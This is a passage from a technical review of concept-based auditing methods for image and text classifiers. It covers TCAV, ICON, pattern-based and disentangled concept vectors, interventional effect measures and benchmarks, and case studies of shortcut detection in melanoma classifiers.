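TCAV may have failed because its score does not depend on the size of the derivatives, so it does not necessarily fall when a concept's influence merely shrinks. Even a method that tracks the decline in influence would be hard to use, because an auditor rarely has a series of models to compare and would still have to identify the shortcut.

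### Why decodability may be the wrong question

Rane and colleagues attribute many false positives to testing whether a concept can be decoded from a layer, as probes and CAVs do. The result depends partly on the auditing dataset. If most melanoma images in that dataset show a ruler, a ruler probe can do well simply because the layer separates melanomas from harmless moles. With the same model, the probe would do worse on a dataset in which rulers were equally common in both groups.

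This criticism fits probes better than TCAV, which also uses the model's gradient, although correlated concepts can still tilt its vector.

Rane and colleagues instead propose measuring how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct answer. Their method, ICON, analyses all the concepts together and also measures how much variation none of them explains.

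### How ICON divides up a layer

ICON combines *partial least squares*, a standard method for relating two large tables of numbers, with a series of ordinary regressions.

1. The auditor makes two tables with one row per image. Table $H$ contains the layer's activations. Table $C$ contains the concept labels and the correct answer. The auditor rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
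2. Partial least squares finds a weighted sum of the activations, $h = Hu$, and a weighted sum of the concepts, $c = Cv$, that have the largest possible covariance. Both weight vectors have length one.
3. The auditor subtracts from each table the part that its weighted sum accounts for, and looks for another pair in the remainder. This continues until a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
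4. For each $h$, the auditor ranks the concepts by their squared weights in $v$ and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variance in $h$ that the concepts before it did not explain.
5. The auditor multiplies these credits by the amount that $h$ contributes to the whole layer, and adds them up over all the pairs.

The importance of concept $k$ is therefore

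$$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k) = \sum_{i} \frac{\|\gamma_i\|^2\, \Delta_{i,k}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)},$$

where $\Delta_{i,k}$ is the credit that concept $k$ gets for the $i$-th pair, and the loadings $\gamma_i$ describe how strongly each activation varies with $h_i$. The importances and the unexplained share always add up to 1, so an auditor can compare scores between layers and between yes-or-no concepts and continuous ones such as age.

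The order in step 4 matters because correlated concepts explain some of the same variance, and which concept this shared variance belongs to cannot be determined from the data. ICON assigns all of it to the concept with the larger weight.

### An example with two correlated concepts

Suppose a layer has a single activation, so there is only one pair, and the auditor lists two concepts, rulers and plasters. The activation and both concepts each have a variance of 1, and random noise makes up the part of the activation's variance that the concepts don't explain.

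| How the activation depends on the concepts | Correlation of rulers and plasters | Plasters alone explain | Rulers alone explain | ICON: plasters | ICON: rulers | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × plaster | 0.6 | 64% | 23% | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.5 × plaster + 0.4 × ruler | 0.6 | 55% | 49% | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.5 × plaster + 0.4 × ruler | 0.9 | 74% | 72% | 74% | 3% | 23% |

In the first row, the activation does not depend on rulers, but rulers alone explain 23% of its variance because they tend to appear with plasters. ICON correctly reduces this to zero.

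In the other two rows, the activation depends almost equally on both concepts. At a correlation of 0.9, ICON gives plasters a score of 74% and rulers only 3%, so an auditor might well dismiss the rulers. If the coefficients were 0.4 and 0.5 instead, the two scores would swap.

*Shapley R²*, which Rane and colleagues compare with ICON, averages the credit over every possible order. It would give plasters 39% and rulers 38% in the last row, which is a much better description. But in the first row it would give rulers 12%, although the activation ignores them. No rule for dividing shared variance is right in both cases.

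Rane and colleagues call their rule a convention, which they chose to reduce false positives. In medicine, however, missing a shortcut is usually the more harmful error. An auditor can partly compensate by checking the weights in $v$, which show which concepts share variance, and reporting "rulers or plasters" as a group. Running ICON again without plasters would also help, because it would raise the score for rulers in the last row from 3% to 72%.

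### The ToyBrains simulation

To measure ICON's accuracy, Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, a program that draws small images of coloured shapes from a known causal model. Their pool contained 100 concepts. Two were *confounders*, which affected both the image and the outcome, and another 13 affected only the image. The other 85 did not affect the image, so their true importance was zero, but 60 of these were correlated with a concept that did affect it.

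The researchers trained 90 networks: six versions of the causal model, five network sizes and three random seeds. For each network, they gave every method the same 500 images and 30 concepts. The true importance of a concept was the share of a layer's variance that resulted from changing the concept in the causal model. They measured error as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|\text{true share}_k - \text{estimated share}_k\big|,$$

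which is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for a completely wrong one.

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| First internal layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second internal layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's main advantage was rejecting irrelevant concepts. When their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes assigned them 8 to 12 times as much importance, while ICON assigned them at most 1.2 times as much. ICON also handled long lists of concepts better. With all 100 concepts, its error at the second internal layer was still about 0.20, compared with 0.40 to 0.85 for the other methods. It needed only about 250 images to reach its best accuracy.

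An error of 0.34 is still large, since it means that about a third of the total importance went to the wrong variables even though the simulation supplied perfect labels. The comparison with probes and CAVs is of limited use because their scores don't measure shares of variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that some of the error for probes and CAVs comes from this difference in scale. The best competitors in the table are a fairer comparison because they are regression methods that measure variance.

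The true importance in this experiment also differs from reliance. In the first internal layer, the 13 concepts that affected only the image accounted for 72–84% of the true importance, although they were useless for predicting the outcome. Their share fell to 1–2% at the output. A high score in an internal layer therefore shows that the layer represents the concept, but an auditor has to follow the concept to the output to judge whether the model uses it. At the output, a simpler regression method called *partial R²* was as accurate as ICON. It measures how much worse a regression on all the concepts becomes when one is removed.

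### A microscope mark in skin images

Rane and colleagues then used real skin images from ISIC 2019, a public collection. They made ten versions of the dataset, with a picture of a microscope lens pasted onto 0% to 90% of the melanoma images in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a network on each. The shortcut raised the accuracy of the nine networks trained with it by 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

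They audited all ten networks on the same test images, in which 10% of the melanomas had the mark. ICON's score for the mark at the output rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the most affected one. These figures are shares of the importance assigned to the 18 listed variables (nine marks or other artefacts and nine diagnoses) and exclude the unexplained part. Early layers of both the clean network and the network trained with 40% marked melanomas represented the mark, as expected, because it was visible in the test images. In later layers, only the network trained with marked melanomas still represented it.

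To test for false positives, the researchers audited the clean network on sets of images in which the correlation between the microscope mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON's score for the mark stayed below 1%, while the linear probe's rose to as much as 12%, and the scores from two kinds of CAV fluctuated but stayed high. In another test, they added a timestamp that none of the networks had seen in training and made it increasingly common in images with the microscope mark. ICON's score for the timestamp again stayed below 1%, while the score from ordinary CAVs ranged from 0.5% to 11% and the score from difference-of-means CAVs was about 9%.

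A method that scored all 18 variables equally would give each one 5.6%, so a score of 9% does not strongly indicate that the network uses timestamps. The last two layers are a poor place to test TCAV. At the output, any single CAV must score exactly 0 or 1, and Rane and colleagues rescaled the scores by their distance from 0.5, which turns both values into the maximum.

They also assumed that a network cannot rely on a mark it never saw in training. The network can't have learned the mark as a shortcut, but its output might still respond to it. A dark ring around a mole could slightly change the melanoma score, for example, and TCAV would count that small change as much as a large one. Pasting the mark onto test images and measuring the change in the clean network's output, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags, would show whether the CAV scores were wrong.

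### What ICON can miss

ICON treats the correct answer as one of the competing variables, which helps it reject concepts that merely accompany the diagnosis. But if a network uses both the lesion and a shortcut, its output may correlate more strongly with the diagnosis than with the shortcut, and ICON then attributes the variance they share to the diagnosis. The last row of the ruler example shows how little variance might be left for the shortcut to explain. In the skin experiment, the audits of networks that had learned the microscope shortcut used images in which its correlation with melanoma was only 0.30. The tests with higher correlations involved marks the networks hadn't learned, so they show that ICON avoids false positives at those correlations, but not that it would still find a real shortcut.

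Poor labels can also make ICON credit the wrong concept. Suppose the activation is 0.8 × ruler plus noise, and plasters have a correlation of 0.6 with rulers. If the auditor's ruler labels have a correlation of only 0.5 with the truth, and the mistakes are random, ICON would give plasters 23% and rulers 7%.

Like probes and CAVs, ICON assumes that layers represent concepts linearly. If an activation responds to very small and very large moles but not to medium ones, a regression on mole size may find no relationship. The response would then count as unexplained, along with the effects of any concepts missing from the list. Rane and colleagues say their method cannot yet separate these two causes.

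The unexplained share also doesn't identify what is missing, and a large share doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. In the skin experiment, it was about 80% or more at every internal layer. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the network trained with 40% marked melanomas, so an auditor who treated a high share as suspicious would have worried more about the clean network. The mark was on the list in both audits, so a better test would be to leave it out and see whether the unexplained share grows.

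### How closely planted shortcuts resemble natural ones

Researchers often model planted shortcuts on real ones. To imitate problems such as hospital tags and differences between scanners, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses faint noise across the whole image, a square in a fixed position and a square whose position varies. The skin images in ISIC 2019 contain natural shortcuts. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), colourful plasters appear near benign lesions, and rulers and skin markers beside malignant ones.

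Natural shortcuts are often weaker and less uniform than planted ones. The correlation between rulers and melanoma in ISIC 2019 is 0.18, compared with 0.30 to 0.94 for the microscope mark in the audits by Rane and colleagues. A pasted mark also looks much the same in every image, while real rulers differ in length, colour and position. This probably makes planted marks easier for a linear method to find.

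Other natural shortcuts have no outline. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 features of breast MRI scans and their patients, and identified two dominant shortcuts: the strength of the scanner's magnetic field, which affects the whole image, and the image's orientation. The blurred background resembles the field-strength shortcut more closely than a hospital tag does, and TCAV missed the blur even when researchers tested for it. Success with tags and stripes may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect scanner effects. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that some datasets contain more complex correlations, but that people find those shortcuts harder to see.

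Natural shortcuts also tend to be correlated with one another, whereas a planted mark is usually correlated only with the class that the researchers chose. For example, ICON identified a patient's sex as a shortcut in a brain-scan model, and sex is correlated with income, weight and much else.

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tried to make the test more realistic by using real features of skin lesions instead of pasted marks. They trained classifiers to detect a single feature, such as an irregular pigment pattern, and checked whether TCAV ranked that feature highest.

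Their first attempt shows that the concept a classifier is trained to detect may not be the one it learns. They trained a classifier to detect "blue-whitish veil", a hazy area on some lesions, using images that another model had scored high or low for the veil. But very few images had much of a veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in their veil scores and by 1.22 in their blood vessel scores, so the classifier could have learned to detect blood vessels instead. TCAV still passed the test, ranking the veil highest in six of eight settings, because its concept examples were chosen using the same scores and had the same imbalance.

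Rahman and colleagues then paired images that differed strongly in one feature but hardly at all in the six others. TCAV identified the correct feature for 11 of 16 classifiers trained on such pairs, but failed for all four vision transformers. The researchers also trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so it should have had nothing to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was 83% as large as the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, far above the 25% limit they had set in advance.

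The matched pairs make the answer key more trustworthy, but they also remove most of the correlation between features. Rahman and colleagues point out that such controls can't reveal the main weakness of methods based on observed associations, which appears when concepts occur together. The 11 successes therefore came under easier conditions than an auditor would face with an ordinary melanoma classifier.

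## Corrected concept vectors and tests by intervention

The last experiment removed the correlation between concepts by selecting matched pairs of images. An auditor who can't find such pairs can try to correct the concept vector, or can change the concept directly and measure how the model's output changes.

### Predicting the activations from the concept

An ordinary CAV comes from a classifier that predicts the concept label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues turn this round and predict the activations from the label. If $t$ is the label and $a$ the list of activations, they fit

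$$a \approx t\,h + b$$

and use $h$ as the concept vector, which they call a *pattern-based CAV*. Each of its entries is

$$h_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_j, t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)},$$

the average change in activation $j$ when the label rises by one. Every activation has its own regression, so none can receive a weight merely for cancelling noise in another. With yes-or-no labels the formula reduces to the difference of means, but it also works for graded concepts, such as the length of a ruler.

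Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in three datasets so that they could compare the vectors with a known direction. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group. The third dataset was a version of FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, in which each of ten classes has one defining part, such as a yellow beak, and the other parts vary at random. They could produce every image with and without the concept, so they took the difference between the two sets of activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, the pattern vectors were closer to this direction than the vectors from a support vector machine. The support vector machine was better at detecting whether the concept was present, and the researchers still recommend classifiers for that purpose.

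Pahde and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the part that defines each bird class. The network has to use this part, so the score should be far from 0.5. Averaged over the ten classes, the pattern vectors reached the maximum distance of 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier vectors fell short. In ResNet18, every kind of vector reached the maximum. They attribute this to poorly localised concepts, but the architecture may be a simpler explanation. Only averaging and a linear step follow ResNet18's last block, so any single vector there has to score 0 or 1, and both are 0.5 away from neutral. The measure also ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so a vector that scored 0, implying that yellow beaks count against the yellow-beaked class, would still reach the maximum distance.

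A more demanding test used the vectors to remove shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues continued training each network with a penalty on the squared directional derivative along the vector, to make the network less sensitive to that direction. If the vector does not capture the timestamp, the penalty acts on something else and the shortcut remains. The table shows accuracy on skin images when every test image had a timestamp.

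| Network | Uncorrected | Best classifier vector | Pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% |

VGG16 improved impressively, and its accuracy on clean images fell by only two percentage points. In the other networks, any reasonable vector gave most of the benefit. With the real plasters in ISIC 2019, the choice of vector made almost no difference. VGG16 rose from 75% to 79% with the pattern vector and to 78% with the best classifier vectors. In an earlier version of the study, Pahde and colleagues reported a clear exception, a ResNet18 trained on the brightened X-rays, where logistic regression reached 74% and the pattern vector 67%.

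The planted concepts also suit the method. There was no reason to expect the timestamp to correlate with anything in the skin images except the class, so the difference of means had little else to pick up, unlike in the earlier example with rulers and plasters.

### Pushing correlated vectors apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, deal with correlated concepts by adjusting all the vectors together. They start from pattern vectors and minimise

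$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2.$$

The first term keeps each vector close to its pattern. In the second term, each row of $C$ is a concept vector scaled to length one, so $CC^\top$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ removes each vector's similarity with itself, and the norm adds up the squares of what remains. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.6 contribute 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, and perpendicular vectors contribute nothing. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

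This can recover the correct directions exactly in the earlier ruler example, where the difference of means for rulers was (1, 0.8). If half the photographs contain rulers, the difference of means for plasters is (0.8, 1). Turning the two vectors away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives (1, 0) for rulers and (0, 1) for plasters.

Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes, and on a version of FunnyBirds in which 70% of the birds with a given beak had a particular tail. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were almost exactly perpendicular on both datasets, and their average AUC for detecting the concepts had fallen only slightly. On CelebA, detection improved for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". With a very large $\alpha$, detection collapsed, because the easiest way to satisfy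 the penalty is to choose perpendicular directions unrelated to the concepts.

AUC is a weak check on whether the adjusted vectors still represent their concepts. In the earlier experiment, support vector machines detected concepts better than the pattern vectors did but pointed further from the true direction. FunnyBirds would have allowed a direct check, because the program that generates its images can redraw a bird with a different beak, but Erogullari and colleagues used it only to measure perpendicularity and AUC.

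Their two applications come closer to testing the meaning of the vectors. In the first, they inserted a necktie into photographs of faces by adding the "necktie" vector to the encoding from a diffusion autoencoder, a network that encodes a face as numbers and can generate a face from altered numbers. The original vector also produced moustaches and glasses. The adjusted vector added the tie with fewer other changes, but the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of successes and failures.

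In the second application, the researchers stamped 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others with a timestamp. They also added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the unstamped ones. They trained a VGG16 to recognise blond hair, then subtracted the timestamp direction from its activations to remove the timestamp's influence. Using the original vector improved accuracy on stamped photographs only slightly and sharply reduced it on clean ones, while the model did well on both with the adjusted vector. However, the researchers had labels for the box as well as the timestamp. An auditor who hadn't noticed the boxes would have had no box vector to separate from the timestamp vector.

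### When concepts belong together

The ruler example works because the network stores the concepts of rulers and plasters in perpendicular directions. There is some reason to expect this in general. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) cites toy networks that stored correlated features in nearly perpendicular directions, but treats exact perpendicularity as an idealisation.

Suppose instead that a network stores "blue" along (1, 0) and "sky" along (0.6, 0.8), so that even a grey sky raises the first activation. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the penalty turns both by the same angle until they are perpendicular, "blue" becomes (0.95, −0.32) and "sky" becomes (0.32, 0.95). The new blue vector represents "blue and unlike a sky". If a beach classifier's output rises with the second activation alone, the derivative of that output along the new blue vector is negative for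 every photograph. Blue therefore gets a TCAV score of 0 and seems to count against "beach", even though painting a wall blue would leave the classifier's output unchanged.

An auditor might prefer to keep blue fixed and adjust only the sky vector, which gives (0, 1). This vector represents what a sky adds apart from its blueness. If a classifier depends only on the first activation, its derivative along this vector is zero, yet adding a sky to a photograph would raise the score. The auditor can still use the adjusted vector to test, for example, whether the model responds to anything about skies besides their colour, but the audit report would have to describe the test that way instead of labelling it "sky". Erogullari and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the user weaken the penalty for chosen pairs. The user then has to decide which concepts belong together, because this can't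 be determined from the vectors alone.

A less drastic solution is to include all the labels in one regression:

$$a \approx t_1 h_1 + t_2 h_2 + \dots + b.$$

Each vector then describes the change that goes with one concept while the other listed concepts stay the same. With enough grey skies and blue walls among the photographs, this would recover (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) without fixing the angle between them in advance. Like ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, it analyses all the concepts together.

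*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) compared the two approaches using 256 visual concepts and a model that matches images with captions. The typical (root-mean-square) similarity between two concept vectors was 0.171 for differences of means and 0.111 for the joint regression. Co-occurrence among the listed concepts therefore accounted for about a third of the overlap. Random directions in the same space would have a typical similarity of 0.063, so some of the remaining overlap probably reflects how the network stores the concepts, although unlisted concepts could also contribute.

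They then tested whether the vectors could be added together. For each of 278 test images, they summed the vectors for ten of its attributes and searched for the image that matched best. The right image was among the top five 57.5% of the time with the joint regression and 65.7% after they made its vectors exactly perpendicular. Training small additional networks to separate the concepts raised this to 72.8%. These networks are of limited use in an audit because they change the activations, so the auditor would be examining a different representation from the one the original model uses. They were also worse at detecting single concepts, with an average AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.907 for differences of means.

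### Changing the concept and measuring the output

All these corrections still estimate a direction from examples that someone happened to collect. An intervention changes the concept and leaves everything else alone. Goyal and colleagues define the *causal concept effect* of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big],$$

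where $I$ is an image and $do(C=1)$ means that somebody sets the concept to "present". Without the *do*, the formula would compare images that already contain the concept with images that don't, and would include the effect of everything else that differs between them.

Their simplest experiment shows how large the difference can be. Each image contains one red or green bar, and the network has to say whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. The researchers varied how closely the bar's colour was linked to its orientation. To measure the true effect of colour, they recoloured each test image and ran the network again.

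| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of recolouring | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignores colour. If the classes are equally common, 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones, so even a perfect network predicts "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars. That explains nearly all of the 0.21. The TCAV score of 0.76 is also misleading, since a neutral concept should score about 0.5. In the other rows, TCAV correctly indicates that colour matters, but its scores are nearly the same for effects of 0.39 and 0.58.

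Intervening on a concept also gives stronger evidence of whether a model uses it than showing that a probe can detect it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and found that probes could recover linguistic properties the task didn't require. In synthetic tasks, probes even recovered properties that had been added to the data at random. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions. A probe can therefore help an auditor choose which concepts to test, but the auditor should not use its accuracy to judge how much the model relies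 on them.

The causal concept effect is an average, so it can hide a model's reliance on a concept. If adding a ruler raises the melanoma score by 0.3 for half the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, the average effect is zero. An auditor should also look at the change for each image.

### Scoring explanations against edited texts

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used individual changes of this kind to build *CEBaB*, a benchmark for explanations. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each rewrite changed one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). For example, an editor might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" and leave a complaint about a rude waiter unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals, and five people rated each one.

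These pairs of texts show directly what a model relies on. When service changed from bad to good, a BERT model's predicted rating rose by 1.42 stars on average, while people's ratings rose by 0.98. For food, the changes were close, at 1.90 stars for the model and 1.84 for people. BERT therefore seems to give service too much weight, which measuring its accuracy would not reveal.

Abraham and colleagues scored each explanation method by having it predict how each edit would change the model's output, then measuring the distance between the predicted and actual changes. They compared the methods with a simple baseline that finds another real review with the ratings the edited review should have, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. The baseline did best overall. Only two methods, neither of them TCAV, matched it on any measure.

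The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. The baseline was given the change the editor had made and estimated ratings for every aspect, neither of which TCAV had. TCAV also measures the response to a tiny step, which is much smaller than the change made by rewriting a review. The result still matters to an auditor, because people who read that a model is "sensitive to service" will usually want to know how its output changes when the service does.

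In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that human edits are an imperfect reference because nobody knows what the reviewer would have written after a better meal. They instead generate the texts from a known causal model. A program draws values for at least eight concepts, and GPT-4o writes a text from them, following a fixed template and an invented author's background. To change a concept, the program sets a new value, updates every concept that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and background. The three datasets cover job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence.

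| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Agreement on which change matters more (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The bottom two methods rank the changes about as well as guessing. Toker and colleagues could apply erasure only to the symptom descriptions and to open models, so the averages for erasure are not strictly comparable with the others. On the symptom descriptions, the best method had an error of 0.36, while edits by a language model had an error of 0.67. This poor result is more surprising, because such edits had beaten matching methods on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model imitates human editors well, which helps when human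 edits are the standard.

They also checked whether the methods could identify the three most influential concepts for a model. In three examples, the best matching method found seven of the nine concepts. It missed race in GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants. A method that combines TCAV with Shapley values, which divide credit among concepts, found two of six in the two examples where the researchers could apply it.

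The two benchmarks also define "effect" differently. In the causal model for job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can also change those parts of the text. A hiring model that used work experience but not gender could then show an effect of gender. This is the right effect to measure for finding out how outcomes would differ if applicants' gender differed, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses gender itself has to hold education and experience fixed.

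### When an intervention changes the wrong thing

Interventions on activations depend on the same vectors as TCAV. Suppose a melanoma model relies only on plasters, and an auditor adds the tilted ruler vector (1, 0.8) to its activations. This raises the second activation, which raises the melanoma score, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the model relies on rulers. The same problem caused the extra moustaches in the necktie experiment, and it can also affect audits that steer language models along a concept vector.

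A large step can also take the activations outside their natural range. Suppose an activation lies between 0 and 1 for every real photograph, and the next layer subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. The output is zero for every photograph, but it becomes positive if the auditor adds 3 to the activation. Abraham and colleagues warn that interventions often create implausible inputs or internal states unless researchers control them carefully. A reasonable precaution is to make the step no longer than the typical difference in activations between examples with and without the concept.

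Editing the input avoids the need for a concept vector, but the edit may change more than the concept. Deleting the mention of lobster from a review also shortens the review. Pasting a ruler into a photograph adds sharp edges, and software that paints over a real ruler may leave a blur. An image generator trained on streets where bicycles and cars appear together may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle.

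Goyal and colleagues measured how far effects estimated from a generator's edits could be from the true effects. In one setting of their bar experiment, the true effect of colour was 0.39. They estimated 0.44 when they generated both the red and the green version of an image, but only 0.04 when they compared an original image with a generated version in the other colour. An auditor who saw only the second estimate would probably have concluded that colour didn't matter.

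They propose two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a concept that is pure noise should have almost none. On coloured digits, where the largest possible effect was 0.2, the first check gave 0.152 and the second 0.003. Failing either check is a good reason to reject an estimate, though passing both doesn't prove it right. An auditor testing the effect of a pasted ruler could add a similar control by pasting in a plain strip of the same size and comparing the two changes in the melanoma score.

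Even a perfect edit can fail to reveal that a model relies on a concept if the model can use another concept in its place. Suppose a model classifies a photograph as melanoma whenever it detects either a ruler or a pen marking. In photographs that contain both, removing only one doesn't change the prediction. The auditor would have to remove both, or test rulers on photographs without pen markings.

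## Case studies of medical models

When researchers plant a shortcut or edit a review, they have an answer to compare an explanation with. Auditors of medical models usually don't, so they have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Researchers studying skin-cancer and brain-scan models have made this decision in different ways.

### Concept vectors for a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019 to recognise melanoma, and it reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images. They wanted to illustrate checks that Yan and colleagues could have made in their 2023 study, which used CAVs from a single layer of a skin-cancer model.

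The probe images came from derm7pt, a dataset in which experts have labelled features that dermatologists look for. The 12 medical concepts included opposites, such as regular and irregular streaks. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three possible shortcuts themselves: rulers, dark borders, and the dark corners that a round aperture leaves in an image. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs.

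The vectors for the possible shortcuts had accuracies of 80–90%. For the medical concepts, accuracy was only 50–65% with random negatives, where guessing would give 50%. This may be partly because random skin images often contain the same features. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) lists irregular dots and globules (small clumps of pigment) in 390 of 823 derm7pt images of melanomas and moles, or 47%. If 47% of the negative examples show the feature, even a perfect detector would have a measured accuracy of only about 76%.

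Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to negative examples in which the experts had marked the feature as absent. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the new vectors had another problem.

### Why opposite concepts looked alike

With "absent" negatives, the vectors for opposite concepts were often more similar to each other than to any other vector, when they should have been less similar. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect it arose because the opposites shared the same negative examples.

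Suppose one activation is 1 when blood vessels are visible, and another is −0.5 when their pattern is regular and 0.5 when it is irregular. Lesions without visible vessels lie at (0, 0). Subtracting their mean from the mean for each pattern gives (1, −0.5) for regular vessels and (1, 0.5) for irregular ones. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. Subtracting the mean for regular vessels from the mean for irregular ones, as in the relative CAVs of Kim and colleagues, gives (0, 1), which represents only the pattern.

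Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores. The similarity of 0.11 is weak evidence for this on its own, because it is small and because regular and irregular vessels have something in common. But together with the low accuracy, it casts doubt on whether the vectors distinguish regular from irregular features, the distinction that matters for diagnosing melanoma.

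### Plausible scores from poor vectors

The TCAV scores did not reveal these problems. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many results agreed across layers. The pattern was much the same for both sets of vectors, including the set with accuracies of 50–65%.

A correlation between the features and the diagnosis could explain this. Suppose that 60% of the probe images with irregular streaks show melanomas, compared with 20% of those without, and that the layer encodes how much a lesion looks like a melanoma but nothing about streaks. The best available classifier for "irregular streaks" would then pick out melanomas, with an accuracy of (60% + 80%)/2 = 70%. Its vector would point towards "melanoma" and get a TCAV score of 1. A feature more common in harmless moles would likewise get a score of 0. Medical textbooks describe these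 correlations, so the scores would match the textbooks whether or not the model used streaks.

The medical vectors also seemed to represent the right part of the image, because their spatial norms were highest in the centre, where the lesion is. However, a vector that represented "melanoma" would have had its highest norms there too.

Lucieri and colleagues audited a network that distinguishes melanomas, moles and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless growths). Features associated with melanoma raised the network's melanoma score and lowered its mole score. This agrees with medical knowledge, so the researchers concluded that the network used the concepts correctly. However, nearly all of these features also raised the score for seborrhoeic keratosis. Lucieri and colleagues explain part of this by citing reports of similar structures in such growths. Alternatively, the vectors may have represented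 "not a mole", since the derm7pt images the researchers used showed only melanomas and moles. Such a vector would raise the scores for both melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis.

An auditor could test this by training the vectors on moles alone, so that the two groups don't differ in diagnosis. Jennah and colleagues used the same kind of control for their heart recordings.

### Two answers for the ruler

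The vectors for the possible shortcuts looked more trustworthy. They were accurate, and in early layers the spatial norms for dark corners were highest in the corners. The norms for dark borders were high only at the top of the image, so Nicolson and colleagues retrained the shortcut vectors on randomly flipped images. Retraining improved accuracy and made the TCAV results significant in more layers. An auditor using the original vectors might have taken the many non-significant results as a sign that the model ignored these features.

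Even after this change, the evidence that the model used dark corners was weak. Rulers seemed to raise the melanoma score in layer 3.4 but lower it in layer 4.2. The accuracy of the ruler vectors differed by less than one percentage point between the layers, which was not a reason to prefer either result. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers.

Layer 4.2 deserves less weight because it is the ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, where each CAV must score exactly 0 or 1. An average score of 0.3 there would mean that 9 of the 30 vectors pointed towards melanoma, and would not measure differences between photographs. Leaving out this layer would remove the contradiction between the two results, but might not settle the question, since the paper describes its results for the possible shortcuts as fairly inconclusive overall.

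Rulers are correlated with melanoma in ISIC 2019, so the model could well have learned to use them. Pasting rulers onto images and measuring the change in the melanoma score would test this.

### Changing the features of generated lesions

Rahman and colleagues tested melanoma classifiers by changing medical features in images. They trained an image generator with seven settings, one for each feature on a dermatological checklist. They then increased one setting from 0 to 1, keeping the other six and the random starting noise fixed, and recorded the change in the classifier's melanoma logit.

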